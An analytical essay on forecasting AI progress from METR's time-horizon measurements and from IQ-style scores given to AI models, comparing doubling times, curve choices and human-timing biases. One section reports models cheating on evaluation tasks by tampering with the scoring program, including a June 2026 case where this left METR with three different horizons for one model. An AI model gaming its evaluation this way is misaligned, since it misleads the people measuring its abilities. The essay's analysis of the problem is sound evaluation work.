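METR released its TH2 suite on 20 November 2026, with results for publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some of the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some are more open-ended. The update by Kinniment and colleagues focuses on abilities relevant to AI research. They found that some of these abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

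The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between January's figures of 89 and 131 days. This doesn't establish that progress slowed after January, because the tasks and the set of models both changed, and January's figures varied widely with the starting date. The new result is more useful as a check on the old suite. If the rapid growth had come from some peculiarity of the TH1.1 tasks, harder and more varied tasks should have brought the doubling time back towards seven months.

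A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth per year. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent rate at about that level, up from threefold per year before 2024, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast period to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could increase their spending on it quickly because it started as a tiny part of their computing budgets, but that can't continue once it takes up a large part. The slowdown had not appeared in the reported trend by November. However, a trend line fitted over several years reacts slowly to a change in the last few months, so the prediction could still come true.

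Measuring how long people take to complete a task gets more expensive as the task gets longer. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at a month-long (167-hour) task, paid $100 an hour, and half of the people failed after working just as long. It would have to pay for about 1,000 hours, or $100,000, for a single task. Having experts estimate the length is much cheaper, so the lengths of the longest tasks in any new suite will probably depend heavily on such estimates, and so will the horizons of the best models.

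### Whose time counts as human time?

Witkin's most serious complaint is about the people METR timed. He calls them an exceedingly small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers, and accuses METR of being less open about this than about how artificial its tasks are. The sample is certainly small. For the 104 longer tasks in the original suite, Kwa and colleagues had 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded. Tasks averaged fewer than three successful attempts each, and some had none. The sample is also select, since most of METR's contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

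It is less clear which way this biases the results. If METR's contractors are faster than ordinary programmers, who would need longer for the same tasks, the horizons are too short. If the comparison is with people who already know the project, the horizons are too long. METR accepts the second point and says that its times best describe someone new to the work, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. The length of a task therefore depends on who does it, and a claim that AI matches human workers is unclear unless it specifies which workers.

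The doubling time is less sensitive to the choice of people. Suppose that the right human time for a task is not METR's figure t but

t′ = c·t^γ

where c and γ are constants. A model's corrected horizon is then c·h^γ, and its logarithm is log₂ c + γ·log₂ h. The constant c moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, and the doubling time becomes T/γ. If METR's contractors were twice as slow as they should have been on every task, γ would be 1 and the doubling time would stay exactly the same. For the bias to matter to the trend, it has to grow or shrink with the length of the task.

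The error in METR's task times could easily vary with task length, because METR uses more estimates for long tasks and may assign more skilled people to hard ones. For example, over the range from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 16 hours, the times could be right at the bottom and wrong at the top.

| What METR's 16-hour tasks really take | Corrected doubling time, if METR's is 131 days |
|---|---|
| 32 hours | 116 days |
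| 16 hours | 131 days |
| 8 hours | 150 days |
| 1.6 hours | 226 days |

Even if a tenfold error affected only the long tasks, the doubling time would be seven and a half months. The apparent acceleration since 2019 would disappear, but growth would still be exponential.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, comes to similar conclusions. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from one or two people or from a guess. Including that uncertainty widens the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

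The same study looks at failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates a task's length. If half of the people give up on a task, the average time of those who finish makes it look easier than it is. Including the failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, so METR's method has understated AI's abilities in this respect. The author could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and asks METR for the data needed to check. By the calculation above, such a bias would mean that horizons had grown faster than METR reports.

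METR responded to doubts about its measurements in its 2025 summary by arguing that the trend is so fast that forecasts can tolerate error. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which take just under two years at seven months each and about ten months at 89 days each. This argument holds if the error affects all tasks equally. It is weaker if the error grows with task length, because the doubling time is then wrong too. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of the paper's authors has also answered critics of the method and maintains that the central findings still hold.

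Witkin is right that the human sample is too small to support claims such as "this model can do what an engineer does in five hours". His criticism weakens the finding that horizons have doubled every few months much less. To undermine that finding, he would need to show that METR's times become badly inflated as tasks get longer, and a small sample doesn't show that.

### How to score a model that cheats

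The estimates also depend on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Counting such a run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving it out makes the remaining runs easier than the full set if models cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest.

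The difference was small while cheating was rare, but it can become large. Suppose a hypothetical model makes 30 attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in 9, cheating in 6 and failing in 15. Suppose also that its odds of success halve each time task length doubles, as Naam's figures imply for Mythos Preview.

| Cheating runs | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
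| Count as failures | 30% | 7 hours |
| Left out | 38% | 10 hours |
| Count as successes | 50% | 16 hours |

In June 2026 METR ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR got three different horizons depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. With a doubling time of 89 days, the gap between 7 and 16 hours in the invented example would equal more than three months of progress. Using the same runs, a forecaster who charted the highest value would see rapid progress continuing, while one who charted the lowest might see a slowdown.

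Cheating and saturation also compound each other. METR has few tasks that the best models regularly fail, so a handful of disputed runs on those tasks can greatly change the estimated task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

### When the trend reaches a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and expected AI to reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour when it came out in February 2025. Going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at seven months per doubling, which gives a date in mid-2029. They also noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, in which case the date would be earlier.

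The horizon has since grown much faster than that trend. A doubling time of seven months would have put it at about 3.6 hours in March 2026. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, and even the lower end of the interval, 8.5 hours, is more than twice the projected value.

The same calculation can start from Mythos Preview. The number of doublings from 16 hours to 167 is

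log₂(167/16) = 3.4

Completing 3.4 doublings takes about 10 months if each takes 89 days, and about 22 months if each takes 196 days. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the interval and for the doubling time reported in November.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 3.6 months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 13 months | 15 months | 28 months |
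| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5 months | 6 months | 10 months |

Counting from March 2026, the central row gives dates between January 2027 and January 2028. The slowest combination in the table gives July 2028, still earlier than the range in the paper. The fastest gives August 2026, which has already passed. METR's measurements can't easily rule out the August date, because the TH1.1 suite could not reliably distinguish a 55-hour horizon from a 167-hour one.

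One indirect estimate suggests that models had not got that far by the autumn. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities to estimate a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. If this refers to 50% success, as seems likely, it is close to the horizon expected in November 2026 if 16 hours in March had doubled every 196 days. Doubling every 89 days would have given about 107 hours. The estimate is weaker evidence than a direct measurement because it assumes that the past relation between the index and the time horizon still holds, but it is a reason not to treat the fastest rate as the default. At 196 days per doubling, a horizon of 35 hours in November 2026 would grow to a working month in early 2028.

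The original projection now looks too late, probably by a year or more. It could still be right, but only if growth soon slows to a doubling time of more than seven months or the human times for METR's long tasks are badly inflated. Confirming that a model has reached the one-month mark will be difficult, because METR would need many tasks that take people longer than a month, so that the model fails some of them.

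## Fitting other curves to METR's data

Forecasting from METR's test results takes two curves. A success curve is used to estimate a model's time horizon from its passes and failures, and a growth curve is fitted to the horizons of successive models and extrapolated. METR uses a logistic curve for success and an exponential for growth, and several analysts have tried replacing one or the other. A different success curve can lower the newest models' horizons by a third or more but usually shifts forecasts by only months, while a different growth curve can shift them by years.

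### Other success curves

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, wrote METR's March 2026 note explaining its regularization mistake. After finding that error, Barry looked for other modelling choices that could matter as much.

The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts near-certain success for a strong model on a task of a few seconds, and a failure to which it gave a 0.1% chance counts ten times as heavily against the fit as one to which it gave a 50% chance. Rare failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and, for a model near the top of the suite, raises the 50% horizon. Barry demonstrated this by editing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the edit only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon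 almost doubled to over 2 hours.

He then tried about ten other methods, including capping success rates at 99.5%, curves with thicker tails, splines and a simple rolling average. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, he left out one family of similar tasks at a time and used the remaining tasks to predict the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, but several others came close.

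The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model scored high on a handful of those tasks, which involve machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry thinks the scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

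The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than they look, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to be among them. When he capped all tasks at eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. He also added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave a larger but very uncertain correction.

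| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Even the lowest figure is just inside METR's published interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. These adjustments hardly change the horizons of older models, so they also slow the trend. Measured from GPT-4's 4-minute horizon in March 2023, Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of 4.7 months if its horizon is 12 hours and 5.5 months if it is 5 hours 20 minutes. Both are well below the original seven months.

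### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

All of these success curves use task length as it stands. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, asked how the difficulty of a task for AI actually rises with the time it takes people. They used METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, up to Claude Mythos Preview. They replaced METR's assumption, that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, with a flexible function f:

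log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here t is the human time, α is the AI's ability and β is a slope that all the AIs share. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, that can rise or stay level but never fall. Barry had also tried splines, but used a separate one for each AI. Because all 26 AIs share a single f, their combined results determine its shape.

Their other model uses item response theory. A task's difficulty equals f(log₂ t) plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

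In both models, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This can mislead a forecaster, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each doubling of task length adds a quarter of a point of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes and a full point above that, while AI ability rises by one point every four months. The horizon then takes about four months to go from 2 minutes to 30, and about 16 months to go from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours. Someone watching only the horizon would see a rapid jump followed by a slowdown, even though ability grew at a constant rate.

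To test their models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Both models beat the logistic curve on all 12 combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks, though for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the new curves nearly coincide with the logistic curve, so the correction barely changes the latest horizons.

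Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential pattern, and their models don't use release dates. They found that their ability scores α, once rescaled, follow METR's published horizons almost exactly, more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of growing ability than of growing task length. Extending it requires knowing how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours, but TH1.1 has no tasks longer than that. The horizon could leap with little gain in ability if there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, or stall while AIs keep improving if difficulty rises steeply there.

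### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Jonas Moss used an item response model in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) to argue that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance on an hour-long task of average difficulty, but half of all hour-long tasks are easier than that by three points of log-odds and half are harder by three. Its chance is 99% on the easy half and 17% on the hard half, so it succeeds on only 58% of hour-long tasks overall. It would average 80% only on much shorter tasks. The same spread in difficulty doesn't change a 50% success rate, because the model's chances on the two halves would be 95% and 5%, which still average 50%.

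METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss got 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones.

Moss is right that the success rate on random tasks is the useful one. But METR already fits its curve to the results on all its tasks, both hard and easy, as METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out in the comments. Moss then withdrew his statement that METR's figures describe tasks of average difficulty. Barry had built a similar Bayesian model, also for random tasks, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Moss concluded that 80% horizons depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. The tenfold claim therefore looks weak, and most of the alternatives in Barry's March note also suggest that METR's 80%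 horizons are too short.

### The sigmoid and its plateau

Changing the growth curve affects forecasts much more. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that a sigmoid fits METR's horizons at least as well as an exponential. They used the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their sigmoid's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, is 6 June 2025.

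The sigmoid missed the horizons by about 5 minutes on average and METR's exponential by about 18. This comparison favours the sigmoid because it was fitted to minimize errors in minutes, while METR's curve was fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A five-minute error is trivial for a model with a two-hour horizon but roughly a hundredfold for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They say they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it.

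Later models allow a fairer test. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted curve's inflection point and had a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the newest model in their data, almost reached that ceiling, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. Moving to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%, and raising the ceiling in proportion gives about eight hours. Even the lower end of Mythos Preview's confidence interval is above that.

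Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate curve with two sources of progress:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability of the underlying language model, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1. Each follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted inflection point in November 2024 for base and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

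By June 2026 both components are at least halfway to their ceilings, so each can at most double and the horizon can at most quadruple. METR's seven-month trend gives a horizon of about five hours for that month, which puts the plateau at no more than 20 hours, or about 30 with the same allowance for new tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to METR's November update, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is above even the 30-hour limit. The margin isn't large, given that the figure comes from press coverage and a different task suite, but there is no sign of the predicted plateau.

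A more general idea in the paper holds up better. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids can look exponential for a long time and then flatten once the last of them levels off. On this view, METR's trend has continued because new methods kept arriving, and it will end if they stop. But a pure product can't explain the recent acceleration, because the percentage growth rate of a sigmoid falls from the start. The growth rate of a product of sigmoids therefore falls too, and its doubling time can only lengthen. The fitted curve avoids this problem because its reasoning term is added to 1 and contributes almost nothing at first. The idea is also hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance how many sigmoids there are, because they can explain any plateau that fails to appear by adding another sigmoid.

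### The case for superexponential growth

Supporters of superexponential growth expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Orban calls this pattern "jolting" and defines it by a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration itself increases. This definition is too broad. Differentiating an exponential just multiplies it by a positive constant, so its third derivative is always positive as well. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative isn't enough to make doubling times shrink. His dimensionless measure,

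J = C‴·C/(C′·C″)

where C is capability and each prime marks a derivative, is more useful. It equals 1 for every exponential and 3 for a simple hyperbola such as von Foerster's. Orban tested his detection method only on simulated data, where it found 85 to 95% of the jolts and raised false alarms in 5 to 15% of cases. METR's series has far fewer points than such a method would need, and an analyst who differentiates noisy data three times magnifies the noise each time. Orban's paper therefore offers a way to look for superexponential growth, but no evidence that AI shows it.

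The AI Futures Project has a more substantial argument for superexponential growth. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if one ever arrives, the project reasons, "the trend must shoot to infinity in finite time". A reader with a background in physics replied that superexponential trends are "unphysical" and that an exponential is usually the right default. But in METR's January note, Kwa calls the argument for eventual superexponential growth a good one.

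The argument holds if such an AI will be built, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend. The horizon could grow exponentially almost until 2040 and become infinite only in the last few months. An infinite horizon may also be less impressive than it sounds. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* redefines the horizon as the point where the AI's success curve crosses that of METR's human testers, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of more than 800,000 years. If one assumes that well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the same method gives 35.9 minutes. Two nearly parallel curves can cross almost anywhere, so a horizon defined this way can become enormous without a large gain in ability.

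The group's own forecasts have moved a good deal later. In April 2025, one forecaster using the time-horizon model in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) had a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. An update a month later moved the median to 2029 and the interval to 2026 to 2052. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding is fully automated.

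In the new model, a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. This assumption can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and Kwa notes that there is little data to determine its value.

### Three curves through the same six models

A simplified calculation shows why the parameter has such a large effect. It uses METR's estimates for the six models from o1 (40 minutes) to Mythos Preview (16 hours), and assumes that each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. As in the singularity argument, n doublings then take T(1 − r^n)/(1 − r), where T is the length of the first, or nT when r is 1. Fitting T and the starting horizon by least squares for three values of r gives the results below. The last row uses 125 working years, or 250,000 hours, which Moss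 takes as a possible threshold for the Automated Coder.

| | Doublings 10% quicker each time (r = 0.9) | Constant doubling time (r = 1) | Doublings 10% slower each time (r = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling, from December 2024 | 4.0 months | 3.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Typical error on the six models | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Horizon in September 2026 | 92 hours | 47 hours | 32 hours |
| Reaches one working month | November 2026 | March 2027 | October 2027 |
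| Reaches 125 working years | October 2027 | March 2030 | October 2036 |

With r = 0.9, for example, the curve starts at 41 minutes and needs 18.5 doublings to reach 125 years. Those doublings take about 40 × (1 − 0.9^18.5) = 34 months, and the horizon becomes infinite six months later.

The superexponential and the exponential fit almost equally well, with typical errors of 12% and 14%. METR's estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so this difference is meaningless. Yet the two curves reach a 125-year time horizon two and a half years apart, and the slowing curve reaches it another six and a half years later. The curves agree on the past because it contains fewer than five doublings, too few for a 10% change per doubling to compound much.

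GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, provides a first check on these curves. Its horizon of about 40 hours falls between the constant and slowing curves, and is less than half of what the superexponential curve requires. This is some evidence against doubling times that shrink by 10% with each doubling, although the errors are large and doubling times that shrink more slowly would still fit. The result doesn't help choose between 2030 and 2036.

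Moss did a more careful version of this comparison using METR's individual task results for models up to GPT-5.2. He fitted an exponential, two curves that allow superexponential growth (a quadratic and a power law), and a sigmoid, and found that all four fit the results about equally well. His exponential had a doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Growth curve | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
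|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |

The sigmoid almost never reached either threshold. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data barely changed his initial guess about that date. He warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

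Kwa objected that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the early models badly. Moss repeated the analysis with all the models and again found little difference in fit, but none of the smooth curves fit a visible kink in the series well. He thought a line with a bend around the time of o1 would look better, though he didn't fit one. A bend would be consistent with the explanation in *METR Time Horizons*, which attributes the recent speed-up to a temporary surge in spending on reinforcement learning. If that explanation is right, neither a single exponential nor a smooth superexponential is the right curve to extend.

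### When an error in level matters

METR's reply that an error in level shifts a forecast by only a few doublings also applies to many of these corrections. Moss, who made the most extreme one, called it "just a level-shift" and said it changes timelines by no more than about a year. In his own tables, switching from tasks of average difficulty to random ones delays the 80% dates by 10 to 20 months, which is still small compared with the differences between the dates that different growth curves give.

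The reply fails if the error affects only recent models, because that changes the slope too. The noise correction for Opus 4.6 is an example. Kwa argues that METR's tasks cover such a wide range of lengths that even an error that grows with task length would hardly affect the long-run doubling time. But he accepts a colleague's point that bad estimates for the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

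It also assumes that growth is exponential. On another curve, the same error can shift the date by much more or much less. In the six-model example, raising the 125-year threshold tenfold delays the date by less than two months if doubling times keep shrinking, by 11 months if they stay constant, and by more than five years if they keep growing. With a sigmoid, the error can determine whether AI reaches the threshold at all. A ceiling of 200 hours is enough for a working month, but if the horizons are ten times too long, the true ceiling is 20 hours and AI never reaches a working month.

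## IQ tests given to AI models

Unlike METR's time horizons, which are measured in minutes and hours, IQ points show only a rank among people. They can still be plotted as a rising trend, and news outlets regularly report new records for AI models. Many of these records come from TrackingAI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott. The top score on its main test rose from 136 in April 2025 to 145 or 150 (reports differ) in April 2026. Models have become much better at the puzzles, but IQ points are a poor basis for a forecast because the best models already answer almost every question on the main test correctly, and a puzzle may not measure the same ability in a model as in a person.

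### How 35 puzzles become an IQ

TrackingAI uses the free online test of Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the society for people with high IQs. Each of its 35 puzzles shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from six options. People get 25 minutes to complete the test. Mensa Norway gives IQ scores only between 85 and 145.

When Lott showed the pictures to AI models in early 2024, they failed. He noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about shapes it had misread, so he described every puzzle in words, precisely enough for a smart blind person to draw it. GPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers over two attempts (Lott, *AIs ranked by IQ*, 2024). That gave it an IQ of 85, the lowest score Mensa Norway gives. Near the bottom of the scale each question was worth three points, so Lott scored weaker models by subtracting three points for each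 right answer fewer than 13.

Random guessing earns an IQ of 63.5 on this extended scale. With six options per question, a guesser gets 5.8 of the 35 questions right on average, about 7.2 fewer than GPT-4. At three points per question, that puts the guesser 21.5 points below GPT-4. A model that scores in the low 60s has therefore shown no ability to solve the puzzles.

Each right answer seems to add a similar number of IQ points at higher scores. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1 got 25 answers right in September 2024 and scored higher than nine people in ten. That rank corresponds to an IQ of about 120, about 35 points above GPT-4, which got twelve fewer answers right. If each of the last ten questions also adds about three points, a perfect score corresponds to an IQ of about 150.

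TrackingAI now gives the original pictures to models that can process images and descriptions to the others. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI can repeat the question up to ten times and counts the latest answer, as Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains. The published score averages the seven most recent attempts. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* criticises TrackingAI for not releasing error bars or explaining how it converts answers into IQs.

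The Mensa Norway puzzles are available online, so a model may have been trained on them. To check for this, Lott created a second set of questions and kept it off the internet. CryptoSlate reports that this set has 100 pattern-recognition questions.

### The scores since 2024

The December 2025 score comes from Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*. For April 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 150, while Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) gives it 145. The two latest offline scores come from Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) and ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

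| Date | Model | Public test | Offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | – |
| September 2024 | o1 | about 120 | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 or 150 | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | – | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 136 |

The two figures for GPT-5.4 Pro differ by fewer than two puzzles. TrackingAI averages recent attempts, so the score may have changed during the month.

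The record score on the public test rose by about 16 points in the seven months before April 2025 and by at most 14 in the twelve months after. CryptoSlate took the rise from 136 to 150 as a sign of "acceleration rather than drift", but two scores can't show acceleration, and adding the earlier score suggests that gains slowed. This doesn't show that AI progress slowed, because a model that already solves nearly all of the 35 puzzles can't raise its score much. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about benchmarks whose scores can't exceed 100%.

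The offline test is more informative. In April 2025, o3 scored 20 points higher on the public test than offline. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 31 points higher, with 95 on the public test and 64 offline. On the public scale, 64 is about the score you would get by guessing, so much of GPT-4o's 95 may have come from familiarity with the questions. In the 15 months since then, the best offline score has risen by 20 points, to the level o3 had reached on the public test.

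That is good evidence that most of the improvement doesn't come from memorised answers. It doesn't rule out training on similar puzzles, and TrackingAI's researchers acknowledge that models may have been indirectly exposed to the format.

Lott's own forecast was fairly accurate. The Deep Dive reported in 2024 that he expected models to start passing 140 in 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 140 on the public test a few weeks before 2026, but the best offline score was still four points short in July 2026.

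### AI IQ, a score without an IQ test

Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, takes a different approach on his website AI IQ. He gives models no IQ test and instead converts their results on existing benchmarks into IQs. At its launch in May 2026 the site used 12 benchmarks in four groups (abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning) and averaged the groups equally:

IQ = ¼(IQ_abstract + IQ_math + IQ_programming + IQ_academic)

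VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest IQ score, about 136. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 75 in October 2023, so the top score rose by roughly 60 points in 30 months.

Shea drew by hand the curves that convert each benchmark result into an IQ. He sets lower ceilings for benchmarks that are easy or that models may have seen in training. A model needs results in at least two of the four groups, and the method lowers its score for the missing ones so that a developer can't raise a model's IQ by leaving out bad results. These precautions are sensible, but they don't determine what shape a curve should have.

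Suppose a model's score on the only benchmark in one group rises from 20% to 60%. One curve might convert these scores to IQs of 110 and 130, and another to 110 and 150. Both curves rank models in the same order, but the overall IQ rises by 5 points with the first and 10 with the second. The speed of progress in IQ points therefore depends on both the models and how Shea draws the curves.

Test designers normally determine which IQ a score corresponds to by giving the questions to a large sample of people. That can't work for a benchmark like FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics, because nearly everyone would score zero. From those results, they couldn't tell whether solving 5% of the problems corresponds to an IQ of 140 or 170.

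Shea's composite covers much more than pattern puzzles, and VentureBeat argues that buyers find it easier to use than a dozen separate tables. Critics object that an average hides how uneven the models' abilities are. One pointed out that GPT-5.5 still failed half of ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. The site treats human IQ as a metaphor, according to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*. That is fair, since an AI IQ of 136 isn't a measured rank among people.

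### Extending the line to 200

At 14 points a year, a score of 150 would take about 3.6 years (50/14) to rise to 200, reaching it in November 2029. Other scores give quite different dates.

| Scores used | Points per year | Date of IQ 200 |
|---|---|---|
| AI IQ, 75 to 136 | 24 | January 2029 |
| Public test, 136 to 150 | 14 | November 2029 |
| Offline test, 116 to 136 | 16 | July 2030 |
| Public test, 136 to 145 | 9 | May 2032 |

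Using Voronoi's score of 145 instead of CryptoSlate's 150 makes the projected date two and a half years later, although both scores are for the same model in the same month and differ by fewer than two puzzles.

These dates all mean little, because an IQ score is a rank among people, and there are too few people for a score of 200 to correspond to a rank. Starting from 150, the trend line would continue as follows.

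| Date | IQ | People with at least this IQ |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 150 | 1 in 2,300 |
| April 2027 | 164 | 1 in 100,000 |
| April 2028 | 178 | 1 in 10 million |
| April 2029 | 192 | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| November 2029 | 200 | 1 in 76 billion |

Equal gains in points correspond to very unequal gains in rank. A 14-point gain makes the score about 43 times rarer in the first year and about 230 times rarer in the third. In the summer of 2029 the line passes 195, a score that only the top-ranked person in the world, about one in 8.3 billion, would reach.

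The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the main IQ tests psychologists use, has norms based on 2,200 people and a maximum score of 160. If IQs follow a bell curve, a sample that size would contain about one person with an IQ of 150 or more. The test's designers almost certainly tested no one at 160 or 170, so they can't observe how people at those levels differ.

The public test can't give a score of 200. Each question is worth three points, so going from 150 to 200 would take 17 more right answers, and a model at 150 has already solved essentially all the puzzles. A forecaster could add harder questions and keep counting, as item response theory allows. The result would measure ability on those questions, but there would be no basis for calling it an IQ.

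### Does a puzzle measure the same thing in people and models?

Even scores within the human range are hard to interpret. An IQ transfers from people to models only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same underlying ability have the same chance on each question:

P(correct | ability, person) = P(correct | ability, model)

In item response theory, comparing AI models with people on an IQ test requires each question to be equally difficult for both. Suppose that describing a puzzle in words makes it two units easier for models, on the ability scale, than the picture is for people. If the discrimination parameter a is 1 for both, a model of ability 0 then does as well on the puzzle as a person of ability 2, so its IQ score overstates its ability.

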